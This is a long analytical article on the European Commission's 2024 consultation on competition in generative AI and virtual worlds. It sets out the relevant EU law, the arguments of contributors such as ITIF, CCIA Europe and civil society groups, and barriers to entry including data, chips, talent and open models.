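# The European Commission's 2024 consultation on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds

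## What the Commission asked and the law behind the questions

In 2024 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, held a public consultation on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds to examine whether a few large firms could come to control these young digital markets. Its Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition), which enforces EU competition law, ran the consultation. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. Virtual worlds are persistent, immersive digital environments in which people work, play, trade or test industrial designs.

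The consultation began on 9 January 2024 with two calls for contributions (together, the call), one on generative AI and one on virtual worlds, both open until 11 March. The European Commission's press release of that day, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), also announced that the Commission had sent requests for information to several large digital firms and was already looking into agreements between such firms and generative AI developers. It was also checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, might be reviewable as a merger.

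The European Commission's *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, which set out both calls, explains why it acted so early. Digital markets can be fast and innovative, but some of their features favour whoever is ahead. Network effects make a service more valuable to each user as others join it. Users may also settle on one service instead of using several (multi-homing), so a newcomer has to persuade them to switch entirely. Either can lead to tipping, where one firm's lead helps it gain more users until it has most of the market. By then, the Commission argued, the firm's position is entrenched and harmful conduct is hard to put right. In a June 2024 speech reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that search, e-commerce and social networks were already close to monopolies and that the task was to avoid repeating the same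 mistakes.

This argument comes from earlier markets and holds only if generative AI behaves as they did. Eight months later, that was still unsettled. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), the policy brief that DG Competition staff wrote after the consultation (the brief), reported that respondents were unsure how strong network effects would be. The Commission has still kept to the general reasoning. Its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) give the spread of network effects and "winner-takes-all" dynamics as a reason to enforce the law vigorously.

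### The two supply chains

Generative AI reaches a user through a chain of separate markets. The chain starts with chips, chiefly graphics processors and similar accelerators, of which Nvidia is the largest maker. Training and running a large model takes thousands of them. Cloud companies assemble the chips in data centres and rent out the computing capacity. A developer also needs data, some public and some licensed from publishers, and engineers who know how to use it. The developer uses these resources to train a foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Some customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material from their own field. The last market in the chain is applications, such as chatbots, office software and phone assistants.

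Competition lawyers call the early stages upstream and the later ones downstream, and much of the consultation concerned firms active at both ends. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell cloud services, develop foundation models and offer applications to final customers, an arrangement known as vertical integration. A start-up may rent computing power from a company whose model competes with its own, and may also need that company's products to reach users. The worry is foreclosure, or shutting out competitors by denying or worsening their access to inputs or customers. But without this arrangement, the start-up might not be able to enter the market at all.

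Virtual worlds were harder to define. In the call document, the European Commission conceded that views differed even on whether there would be one virtual world or many. Kowalski and colleagues later sorted the industry into layers. The first layer is the enabling technologies, which are headsets, fast networks, chips, cloud computing and AI. Platforms run on these technologies, such as Meta Horizon for social life or Nvidia's Omniverse for industry. Companies then sell services on the platforms, such as virtual classrooms, remote surgery and furniture shops where buyers can see a sofa in their own living room. One important industrial use is the digital twin, a virtual model of a physical thing such as an engine or a factory, which engineers use to find faults before they occur.

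In its press release, the European Commission estimated that venture capital investment in AI in the EU was more than €7.2 billion in 2023, and that the European virtual worlds market was worth more than €11 billion. The first figure covers all AI, not just generative AI, and neither figure measures how concentrated the markets were.

### The legal tools

Four sets of rules stood behind the questions, and they bite at different moments.

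Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits firms from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, for example by sharing out markets or limiting technical development or investment. A prohibited agreement is automatically void, though exemptions are possible. The article can apply even if neither firm is dominant or controls the other, so an exclusive contract between a cloud company and a model developer could fall under it even if no shares changed hands.

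Article 102 concerns the conduct of a single powerful firm, or occasionally of several together. It bans the abuse of a dominant position and gives examples: unfair prices, limits on technical development that hurt consumers, worse terms for some trading partners than for others, and contracts that force a buyer to accept unrelated obligations (European Union, 2016). Dominance itself is lawful. As the European Commission repeats in its 2026 guidelines, a firm may become dominant through skill, but it then has a special responsibility not to distort competition. Those guidelines are the first of their kind. According to the DG Competition web page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission adopted them on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities. Contributors in early 2024 used the 2009 guidance, as amended in 2023.

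An Article 102 case requires proof of dominance, which usually starts with defining a market and calculating market shares. Those shares are hard to calculate when many products earn little or no revenue. Kowalski and colleagues suggested that revenue might be a poor measure of a foundation model developer's market power, and that investigators could instead look at numbers of users, the volume of text processed, downloads, or the computing capacity used to produce a model's answers.

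The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation, requires firms to notify the Commission of certain deals before completing them, and the Commission can block a deal that would significantly impede effective competition. The regulation applies only to deals that meet two tests.

The first test is whether there is a lasting change in who controls a business, where control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over it. This influence can come from shares, contracts or any other means, separately or in combination. The regulation sets no minimum shareholding, so a minority investment may qualify if the investor can in practice decide the company's course. If the investor cannot, the regulation does not cover the deal, however large the sum. The question about Microsoft and OpenAI was whether Microsoft's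 investment gave it decisive influence over OpenAI.

The second condition is turnover. Under the main rule, the firms must together have worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have EU sales above €250 million. An alternative rule lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds minimum sales in at least three member states. (Neither rule applies if every firm involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state.) Suppose a platform with tens of billions of euros in EU sales buys all of a model developer that sells €40 million a year there. The developer's sales are too low under both rules, so the deal does not meet the EU thresholds, even if the price is several billion euros. The thresholds measure current sales, which are a poor guide to the value of a young firm whose main assets are its researchers and technology. National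 authorities may still be able to review such a deal, and in some circumstances it can be referred to the Commission.

The newest of the tools is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) (DMA). It imposes fixed duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, without the Commission having to prove that any particular conduct was an abuse. The duties attach to "core platform services", a closed list of ten that includes search engines, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The law presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it meets tests of size and reach:

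- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service, a level it must have reached in each of the last three years.

The Commission can also designate a firm below these figures as a gatekeeper after an investigation. At the end of 2025, there were seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services between them, according to the Commission's annual report on the law.

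Generative AI is not on the list. Kowalski and colleagues explained that it can still come under the DMA if a developer itself offers a listed service and meets the gatekeeper tests, or if a gatekeeper builds AI features into a service that the Commission has already designated. A standalone chatbot that fits no listed category is not covered. In its first review of the law, on 28 April 2026, the Commission decided against adding generative AI for the time being, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The law firm Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* shows that the Commission preferred to work with the existing categories, including virtual assistants.

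### Twenty-two questions

The European Commission asked twelve questions about generative AI. In the first few, it asked which inputs a firm needs to build, train and distribute a system, what keeps new firms out, what makes a company succeed, which competition problems were likely, and who would make the money. In others, it asked whether open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify, compete effectively with proprietary ones, and what role data plays. It also asked whether a lack of interoperability, where one firm's components do not work with another's, would endanger competition.

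Questions 9 and 10 were the most closely related to the deals that DG Competition was already examining. In question 9, the Commission asked whether vertically integrated companies "enjoy an advantage compared to other companies". The neutral wording is appropriate because an advantage may come from efficiency as easily as from exclusion, and EU law does not forbid having one. In question 10, the Commission asked why large companies invest in or buy small AI providers, and how this will affect competition. The question covers investments and acquisitions together, though the law treats them very differently.

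In the last two questions, the Commission asked whether generative AI would require changes to EU antitrust concepts and to the tools and practices of antitrust investigation. In EU usage, "antitrust" normally means Articles 101 and 102. The Commission did not ask in either list whether to change the turnover thresholds for mergers or the DMA's list of services, where the law's reach over AI was most in doubt. Several contributors who wrote about virtual worlds still said they wanted a wider DMA with lower thresholds.

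The ten questions on virtual worlds followed a similar plan, starting with entry barriers and ending with the same two questions on antitrust law. The Commission also asked who the key players were, whether firms would carry existing market power into virtual worlds, which new entrants might appear in the next five to ten years, whether the technology would rest on open standards, and how firms would make money from data. Vertical integration appeared only as one example in a list of possible drivers of competition, and the Commission did not ask about large firms buying into small ones. It was largely collecting forecasts about virtual worlds. Nine of the ten questions use the word "expect", compared with two of the twelve on generative AI.

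### The responses and the brief

DG Competition received about 120 contributions on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. Most of those on generative AI came from companies and business representatives, and the rest came from academics, policy groups, public authorities, civil society and law firms. Contributors on virtual worlds included businesses, academics, national authorities, associations and private citizens, but Kowalski and colleagues gave no breakdown.

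In March 2024, alongside the consultation, the Commission sent formal information requests under its antitrust rules to firms including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok, according to a speech by Vestager that IEU Monitoring reproduced. She gave the speech at a workshop on 28 June. *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI* (Vandenborre, 2024) reports that three panels there debated virtual worlds, generative AI and the role of enforcement. On 19 September the Commission published the brief, along with the submissions and a recording of the workshop.

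The contributions are good evidence of which arguments firms and experts were making in early 2024, but they cannot show how common a practice was, and a count of submissions for and against a proposition would have little value. Contributors were self-selected, and many had a financial interest in the answers. They could also choose what to answer, because the questions were "for orientation only". A topic that drew few comments may have been unimportant, or the people interested in it may not have had time to respond.

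The brief cites responses by question number and never by contributor. For instance, its list of five competition risks in generative AI has a footnote to the responses to question 4, which doesn't show how many firms raised them or whether those firms were cloud companies or their customers. Readers can only partly trace such claims through the published submissions, because contributors could ask for anonymity and keep confidential passages out of the public version. On generative AI, the brief also draws on interviews and DG Competition's parallel investigations, so some of its statements may rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Evidence from the investigations may also be stronger, since an investigator can demand documents that no company would volunteer to a consultation.

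The brief is not legally binding. Its disclaimer states that its authors are responsible for its contents, and the accompanying notice, the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), repeats that the text does not represent a Commission position. A company could not rely on the brief in court as a promise of how the Commission would treat a partnership, and the Commission could not cite it as a finding that anyone had broken the law. Its passages on current cases deserve more weight than its legal status suggests, because the staff were describing their own department's work.

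## What contributors argued: an open market or a concentrated one

In the published submissions, industry groups described generative AI as a young market that new firms were entering easily, and asked the Commission to leave the law as it was. Civil society groups said a few companies already controlled it. Both sides cited the same start-ups as evidence, chiefly OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, and the French model developer Mistral AI, which began work in 2023.

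### The case for an open market

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the European Commission's Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds* that neither data nor talent was a barrier to entry. ITIF said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had built leading models without the mass of user data that Meta and X hold, and that developers could use public web pages, government datasets, licensed archives or synthetic data (material generated by another model). On talent, it said that Mistral had succeeded with fewer than 50 employees.

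ITIF estimated that the computing power to train GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of the time, cost under $50 million, which it considered a large sum for an individual but no obstacle for a firm in this business. It based the estimate on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for about 2,300 hours, or 57.5 million chip-hours, at less than a dollar per chip-hour. The total stays under $50 million only if the price is below about 87 cents per chip-hour, and it leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. A study on the same side of the argument, paid for by the trade association CCIA Europe, cited a reported cost of more than $100 million.

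ITIF saw further evidence in the intense competition among the leading developers. Anthropic's Claude models had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI offered 128,000 and Google up to a million, yet chat subscriptions stayed at about $20 a month. ITIF also doubted that vertical integration gave firms a decisive advantage, because the large companies had integrated to such different degrees. One of its examples, that Amazon was not building large language models, was wrong because Amazon already had its own, called Titan.

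The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) represents companies in more than 100 countries. Its *Response to the European Commission's call for contributions on competition* (2024) lists 36 model developers and finds "no material barriers" to obtaining data, computing capacity, capital or expertise. But in the same sentence, ICC conceded that access to data and computing capacity was "more concentrated". It also wrote that new firms could grow quickly if they had funding and could either get the essential inputs or find a partner, which is close to assuming the point in dispute. ICC accepted that vertical integration could give a company an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy, and said authorities should stop such companies from withholding inputs or supplying them on unfair terms.

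The most detailed evidence for this side came from CCIA Europe, whose members are technology companies. Its short summary, *Call for contributions on generative AI and competition* (2024), accompanied a study by economists at the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Abecasis, De Michiel and colleagues, 2024). The economists used a Stanford University database to count more than 250 foundation models from 94 organisations since 2018. Of these, 57% had an open licence, and a third had appeared since August 2023. Venture capital investment in generative AI rose from $4.3 billion in 2022 to $22.4 billion in 2023. The economists argued that this money lowered barriers to entry because start-ups could use it to buy expensive inputs.

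These numbers show a great deal of activity, but they are weaker evidence that the market is open to new firms. The database may count several versions of one model separately, and a developer that releases a small specialised model may not be able to train a leading one. According to the study, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Google provided about 30% of investment in data and AI start-ups, so some of the money that was supposed to help newcomers challenge the large firms came from those firms.

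CCIA Europe's press release, *Generative AI Thriving in Competitive EU Market, New Study Finds*, said there were no competition issues "whatsoever" that would justify regulatory intervention. The economists found no immediate problem either, but they called foreclosure "still a risk" and wanted authorities to assess partnerships between cloud companies and start-ups case by case. They thought a partnership was more likely to do harm if it gave the large firm control, exclusive rights or privileged access to the start-up's technology. CCIA Europe agreed in *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), its statement of 11 March, that such partnerships could raise concerns, especially where the large firm already had market power and used it to gain ground in another market. In 2025 it commissioned a second consultancy, RBB, whose *Prompt (market) response* (2025) again reported no evidence that the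 feared concentration was likely.

ITIF, ICC and CCIA Europe all wanted the Commission to rely on existing law. ITIF argued against new laws for generative AI because the market was young and changing fast. In its answers on virtual worlds, it also cited the precedent of the early internet, when the EU applied its existing competition rules to the new kinds of business that search engines and online marketplaces created. ICC thought enforcers might need new theories of harm (explanations of how conduct or a deal would damage competition) but no new powers. CCIA Europe added that developers would soon have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, and that further rules would be premature. This argument has some merit, since a law drafted for the market of early 2024 could easily have regulated the wrong thing. But the internet is an awkward precedent, because ITIF's opponents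 thought competition enforcement in digital markets had failed over the past two decades.

### The case that power is already concentrated

Eight civil society groups made that criticism in a joint submission: the Open Markets Institute, the AI Now Institute, ARTICLE 19, the Mozilla Foundation, Foxglove, SOMO, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Rebalance Now. In response to the start-up argument, they said that a company can build an excellent model and still depend on its competitors at every step.

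To train the model, the start-up has to rent computing power, mostly from the largest cloud companies. It then needs more computing power for as long as customers use the model, so the groups doubted that public supercomputers would help much if governments offered them only for training. To reach business customers, the start-up may have to sell through a cloud company's model marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock, alongside that company's own products. The companies with the widest distribution also learn the most from how people use AI, which helps them improve their products and attract more users.

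The groups called the partnerships that result from this dependence "lopsided". The large firm provides money and computing power in return for privileged or exclusive access to the start-up's technology and some influence over its decisions. Both then have a reason to compete less. The start-up could lose its supplier if it competed too hard, and the large firm would undermine its own investment.

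ITIF cited Anthropic's training of Claude on Google Cloud as evidence that computing power was available, while the civil society groups would count the same fact as dependence. Which reading is right depends on whether the start-up could have gone elsewhere, and that varied. According to press reports that Abecasis and colleagues compared, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic had non-exclusive arrangements with both Google and Amazon. The groups' account therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. The groups also acknowledged that some of the harms they described were still hypothetical and that they were reasoning from how the same companies had behaved in other digital markets.

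They made four proposals:

- The Commission should be able to investigate a whole market and propose remedies for it, as the British and German authorities can. It can already study a sector, but Articles 101 and 102 allow it to act only against particular firms.
- The DMA should cover more of the AI supply chain. The Commission should investigate whether to designate large cloud services such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and whether to add foundation models to the list of core platform services.
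- EU merger control should cover minority investments that harm competition without giving the investor control. Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States can already review such deals.
- The law should presume that acquisitions by dominant firms are illegal unless the buyer can show that the deal would not significantly impede competition. This rule could apply to all dominant firms or only to those in technology.

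The presumption against acquisitions would be the most radical change, because it would move the burden of proof from the Commission to the buyer. But the groups worried most about partnerships, so their proposal on minority investments was more relevant to AI. They exaggerated the limits of the current law when they wrote that control typically requires majority ownership, because the EU Merger Regulation sets no minimum shareholding. In ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI 'partnership' merger inquiry* (2024), some civil society groups had already asked the Commission to use the regulation against Microsoft's latest investment in OpenAI.

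The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was equally worried about dependence. Its main example was Mistral, which had agreed a €15 million investment from Microsoft in February 2024. The institute saw this as an incumbent buying into a challenger before the challenger became a threat. That is hard to accept, since the investment was small next to the roughly €385 million Mistral had raised elsewhere, and early reports suggested that Microsoft got neither control nor exclusive rights. Mistral also received use of Microsoft's supercomputers and access to its customers, which is stronger evidence of dependence.

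The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) also argues that market concentration makes AI less safe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the cloud market, and customers could not easily move their systems from one to another. If attackers disabled one of these clouds, they would also cut off the models running on it and every application that used those models, and a hospital or bank could not quickly restart its systems elsewhere. A flaw in a widely used model could likewise affect every application that depends on it. The institute added that companies had produced 32 leading models in 2022 and universities only three, which made it harder for academics to study the risks.

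This is a reason to worry about concentration even when prices are low and products are good, but it supports interoperability at least as much as having more competitors. With ten incompatible clouds, a single attack would hit fewer customers, but those customers would find it just as hard to switch providers. Spreading the technology more widely also has risks. The institute itself warned that a developer cannot recall a dangerous open model after people have downloaded it. The remedies it proposed went further than those of the eight groups. It wanted the Commission to regulate large cloud and model providers like public utilities, and to consider structural separation, which would prevent a company from owning both general-purpose models and the platforms it could use to favour them.

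### Microsoft against Google

The largest companies also disagreed with one another. Microsoft argued in its submission that only Google was strong and independent "at every AI layer from chips to a thriving mobile app store" (quoted in Reuters, *Microsoft singles out Google's competitive edge in generative AI*, 2024). Google made its own AI chips and could train its models on its search index and on YouTube, which had an estimated 14 billion videos. Google and Apple could also build on the voice assistants already on people's phones. Microsoft said that every other company needed partnerships, and that encouraging these partnerships would help prevent any firm from gaining an unfair advantage through vertical integration.

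According to Fox Business' *Microsoft tells European regulators Google has an edge in generative AI*, a Google spokesperson replied that they hoped the Commission would look at companies that were less open than Google Cloud, or that had long locked in their customers and were now doing the same with AI services.

Microsoft and Google both thought that power in an older market could carry over into AI, and each blamed the other. Microsoft had an obvious interest in defending partnerships while DG Competition was examining the company's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft's claim about Google was also too strong. In *Generative artificial intelligence*, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, described both Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as present across the entire value chain. The authority did agree with Microsoft that YouTube gave Alphabet a major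 source of training data.

### The June workshop

The French authority issued this opinion, numbered 24-A-05, on 28 June 2024, and its president, Benoît Cœuré, presented the findings at DG Competition's workshop the same day. After consulting about 40 parties and 10 associations, the authority concluded that barriers to entry were high. Specialised chips were expensive and had been in short supply since 2023, and the cloud seemed to be the only way to get enough computing power for training. Engineers needed skills that they could acquire only by working with models. Developers also had to raise large sums repeatedly.

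The Autorité de la concurrence identified eight areas of risk, from the conduct of chip suppliers to collusion. One was the hiring of whole teams, and it cited Microsoft, which had recruited most of the start-up Inflection's 70 staff. In March, ICC had named Inflection among the promising young firms that it said showed how open the market was.

Despite this diagnosis, none of the authority's ten recommendations required new legislation. It wanted the Commission to consider designating cloud marketplaces for AI models under the DMA, similar to part of the eight groups' proposal. It also suggested letting companies pay to use public supercomputers, and asking gatekeepers for more information about their minority investments when they report acquisitions under the DMA.

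Olivier Guersent, the director-general of DG Competition, summarised the consultation in his keynote. He reported that access to data, chips, cloud capacity and expertise could become a barrier, and that a number of contributors wanted any regulation to come neither too early nor too late. Vestager expressed a view close to Cœuré's in the speech that IEU Monitoring reproduced. She said that only a few companies had the inputs for large foundation models, but that the Commission would continue to apply its "trusty merger and antitrust rules". She considered partnerships generally good for competition, although exclusive rights could entrench a firm's position. She announced that the Commission had found that Microsoft did not have lasting control over OpenAI, and that it was now asking about exclusivity clauses in their agreement.

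The panel on generative AI included Dominique Costesec of Google, Blanche Savary de Beauregard of Mistral AI, a data scientist from the drug company Novo Nordisk and a professor of software engineering. Vandenborre reported that they broadly agreed that a start-up needs computing power, good data, investment and talent together, and that only a few companies have access to them. ITIF had conceded less. The panellists also agreed that authorities should treat partnerships as pro-competitive, because too much enforcement could discourage large firms from forming them. Two of the four speakers had a direct interest in that conclusion, since Google had invested in Anthropic and Mistral had an agreement with Microsoft. None of the eight civil society groups had a speaker on any of the three panels.

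Panellists were less certain about how to bring in new firms. They doubted whether public supercomputers and smaller models would be enough. Open-source models helped only partly, since most developers released only the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Another company can use the weights to adapt a model, but they give it little help in training its own foundation model. Vandenborre attributed few of these remarks to individuals, so it is unclear where Google and Mistral differed.

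The enforcement panel brought together officials from the Portuguese and Hungarian authorities, a competition lawyer and Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms. Some of the ideas went well beyond the keynotes. One was to regulate generative AI like a public utility so that everyone could obtain key inputs on equal terms. A panellist also asked whether authorities should judge AI mergers on a "balance of harms" instead of a balance of probabilities. The Commission must currently show that harm is more likely than not. On a balance of harms, it could also consider the size of the harm, and might block a deal with a 30% chance of creating a lasting monopoly.

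The panel on virtual worlds spent much of its time on interoperability. Its members wanted users to be able to move between platforms but did not agree on how far this should go. The submissions on virtual worlds had divided much as those on AI had. *Competition in Virtual Worlds* (2024), from the University of Glasgow research centre CREATe, predicted many of the entry barriers familiar from other digital markets. ITIF thought the market too small for any company to distort competition, since the three leading headset makers had sold only 20.3 million units between 2016 and 2021. But one Meta headset, the Quest 2, accounted for three quarters of those sales, and a firm can dominate a small market. ICC distinguished consumer platforms from industrial ones, where it saw many new entrants and thought regulation more likely to do harm.

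### Two separate disagreements

Almost no contributors disputed which inputs a generative AI developer needs, and even ICC accepted that access to some of them was concentrated. They disagreed about whether this concentration is a barrier to entry if a start-up can still get the inputs through a deal with a large competitor. ITIF and ICC saw these deals as a way into the market, and CCIA Europe largely agreed, though it had a reservation about how firms designed them. The civil society groups saw the need for such deals as itself the barrier.

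Contributors also disagreed about whether existing law was enough, which is a separate question from whether the market was open or concentrated. The French competition authority, for example, found high barriers to entry but asked for no new legislation. To justify new powers, the civil society groups needed to show not only concentration but also harmful deals or conduct that the Commission could not address with its existing powers.

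## What keeps new firms out of generative AI and virtual worlds

Kowalski and colleagues wrote that any of the main inputs to generative AI (data, chips, computing and cloud capacity, and expertise) could be a barrier to entry, depending on the circumstances, but they did not find that any definitely was. An input keeps new firms out when they cannot get enough of it or when their larger rivals get it on better terms. High cost alone does not make an input a barrier, because the established firms had to pay it too.

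### Data

A developer begins with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text, images or other material. Early developers did this successfully with public data, which ITIF took as proof that data was no obstacle. Kowalski and colleagues thought newcomers would find it harder. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, but copyright holders can refuse unless the copying is for scientific research, and nobody yet knew how courts would treat AI training. A developer could avoid the risk by buying licences from publishers and news outlets, but these were already expensive enough to be a significant barrier for start-ups unless a large platform was paying. Synthetic data was useful but could not fully replace good real-world data.

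Later prices support the point about licences. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, an assessment for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Kullas (2026) reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp was worth over $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. That is roughly $50 million a year for one publisher, about what ITIF thought the computing power to train GPT-4 had cost. A start-up can train a model without News Corp's archive, but if most good publishers charge on this scale, it will have to do without material that its rivals have.

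The copyright risk also became more concrete. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. It held that memorising the lyrics in a model counted as reproducing them, and that the exceptions for text and data mining did not cover this. Two months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright claim. Küsters and Kullas treat the settlement as a precedent for paying for training data. That goes too far, because it concerned pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded. Still, few start-ups could survive a claim of that size.

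Küsters and Kullas nevertheless considered data only a moderate concern, partly because synthetic data had become more useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 600,000 synthetic examples of reasoning to improve its R1 model's mathematics and coding. However, it used them after pre-training, so R1's training is consistent with the staff's view that a developer needs real data to start with.

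### Chips and computing power

At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly 12 months for an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, according to a September 2024 brief by Kowalski and colleagues. They put the current wait at three to four months, but that figure was already seven months old. It appears in a February 2024 Tom's Hardware article, *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*, about a note by the bank UBS that put the earlier wait at 8 to 11 months. The same footnote in the brief also cites a newer article, Klotz's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (2024), which gives a wait of 8 to 12 weeks.

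The newer figure makes chips look less scarce, but it came from a manager at Dell Taiwan and does not apply to every buyer. Klotz added that companies such as OpenAI were still short of chips because they needed tens or hundreds of thousands to train their models. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* likewise describes some companies selling spare H100s while developers of large language models still had supply problems. The average wait therefore understated the difficulty for the firms the consultation was about. Shortages can also return with each new generation of chips. Küsters and Kullas reported that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was also in short supply.

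Kowalski and colleagues put the price of an H100 at up to $30,000 or $40,000. At those prices, a start-up buying 5,000 would pay $150 million to $200 million, before spending anything on buildings, networking, cooling or electricity. The 25,000 chips in ITIF's estimate for GPT-4 would cost $750 million to $1 billion. The Commission's later plans imply similar costs. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to an international meeting of competition authorities, describes five planned "AI Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced processors each, for about €20 billion in total, or up to €40,000 per processor.

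Most start-ups would rent chips instead. Using 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 10.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at $1 an hour, slightly more than the rate ITIF assumed for the older A100. Renting makes entry affordable for a firm that could not raise $150 million, but the firm may find it hard to leave its cloud provider. Kowalski and colleagues blamed this on free credits, discounts for committed spending, software licensing terms and incompatible systems. A newcomer without a large partner would also pay full price for computing power that start-ups with one could get at cost.

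Cheaper chips were available, including AMD's competing MI300X, which another article in the brief's footnote priced at $10,000 to $15,000. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explain why customers did not just switch. Nvidia built a software environment called CUDA around its chips, and CUDA became the industry standard, so a customer who changes chips may also have to replace software and perhaps reconfigure the data centre. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips but have typically offered them only through their own clouds.

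A new chip designer would also face bottlenecks further up the supply chain, which the brief did not examine. In 2024 the management of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

This part of the supply chain had not become more open by 2026. Küsters and Kullas still called computing power the most significant bottleneck, and added that only the largest companies could reliably get enough electricity and grid connections for new data centres. Kowalski and colleagues had seen the start of this race for electricity in Microsoft's agreement with the investor Brookfield for more than 10.5 gigawatts of renewable power, reportedly almost eight times the previous record for a corporate purchase. Jackson and Hogg estimate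 Nvidia's share of AI chips at over 80%. This is safer than Küsters and Kullas's figure of as high as 92%, for which they cite an article about graphics cards for personal computers. The three largest cloud companies still had 63% of the cloud market in mid-2025, although specialists such as CoreWeave had begun to rent out AI chips as well.

In the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a collection of summaries from national authorities and others, Japan's competition authority reported more competition in computing resources for running AI models than for training them, with new firms entering the market for running them. In the same collection, the business advisory body BIAC argued that investment by many companies showed that the sector was dynamic, but it accepted that chip supply was concentrated.

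### Talent

Respondents told DG Competition that highly qualified AI experts were scarce and that start-ups struggled to match the pay at large companies, especially American ones. A start-up can offer shares instead, which may be worth a great deal if it succeeds.

The consultation found no widespread use of non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join or start a rival company. This matters because the people best able to found a new AI company usually work for an established one. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, for example. Free movement also helps large companies, which can outbid a start-up for its engineers and sometimes hire almost all of them at once. Talent is still a weaker barrier than chips, because a large company's engineers can leave to compete with it.

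### Running costs and user feedback

A generative AI service uses chips and electricity for every answer, whereas a social network that has built its systems can serve one more user for almost nothing. Kowalski and colleagues thought that these running costs, on top of the cost of pre-training, strongly favoured large firms. Unless an investor pays for the computing power, a start-up cannot easily give its product away to millions of people until it becomes popular, as many internet companies did.

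But the leader also has to pay for each answer, so its cost per user does not fall towards zero as it grows, and a rival with a more efficient model can undercut it. Running costs favour a large firm most clearly when it owns the data centres and the start-up has to rent from it.

Kowalski and colleagues were less sure than the eight civil society groups that user feedback would help the leading firm. A developer cannot keep adding new data to a model after pre-training without repeating an expensive process. But it can learn from users when they correct the model's mistakes, rate its answers or upload documents. An application may also become more attractive as more outside services connect to it through plug-ins.

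By 2026, no company's models had moved steadily ahead of the rest, as they should have if these effects were strong enough to keep rivals out. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy paper published that June, tracked which language models gave the best performance for their price. The number of developers with a model in this group rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stayed there for only a few months. Feedback may still tie users to a product even when it does not improve the model. Küsters and Kullas noted that people could not transfer their past conversations, and the personalisation based on them, from one chatbot to another.

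### What makes entry easier

Until 2024, developers mostly improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, relying on so-called scaling laws. Kowalski and colleagues saw signs of an alternative in smaller, more efficient models that could run on a phone without an internet connection. If small models are good enough for many uses, a newcomer needs fewer chips, and each answer costs less. The user's phone supplies the computing power, but the newcomer still needs a way to get its model onto the phone, and a large competitor may control that.

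Open models can save a newcomer the cost of pre-training altogether. Kowalski and colleagues distinguished four degrees of openness:

- fully open models, for which the developer releases the source code, the weights and the training data;
- partially open models, for which it releases the weights but not the source code;
- closed-source models, which outsiders can use through an interface without seeing the code;
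- fully closed models, for which outsiders get no access to the code, the weights or the output.

They gave Meta's Llama as an example of an open-source model, but Meta did not publish the model's training data, so Llama is not fully open by their own definition. This matters for competition because a company that builds on Llama can sell products immediately but relies on Meta to release the next version.

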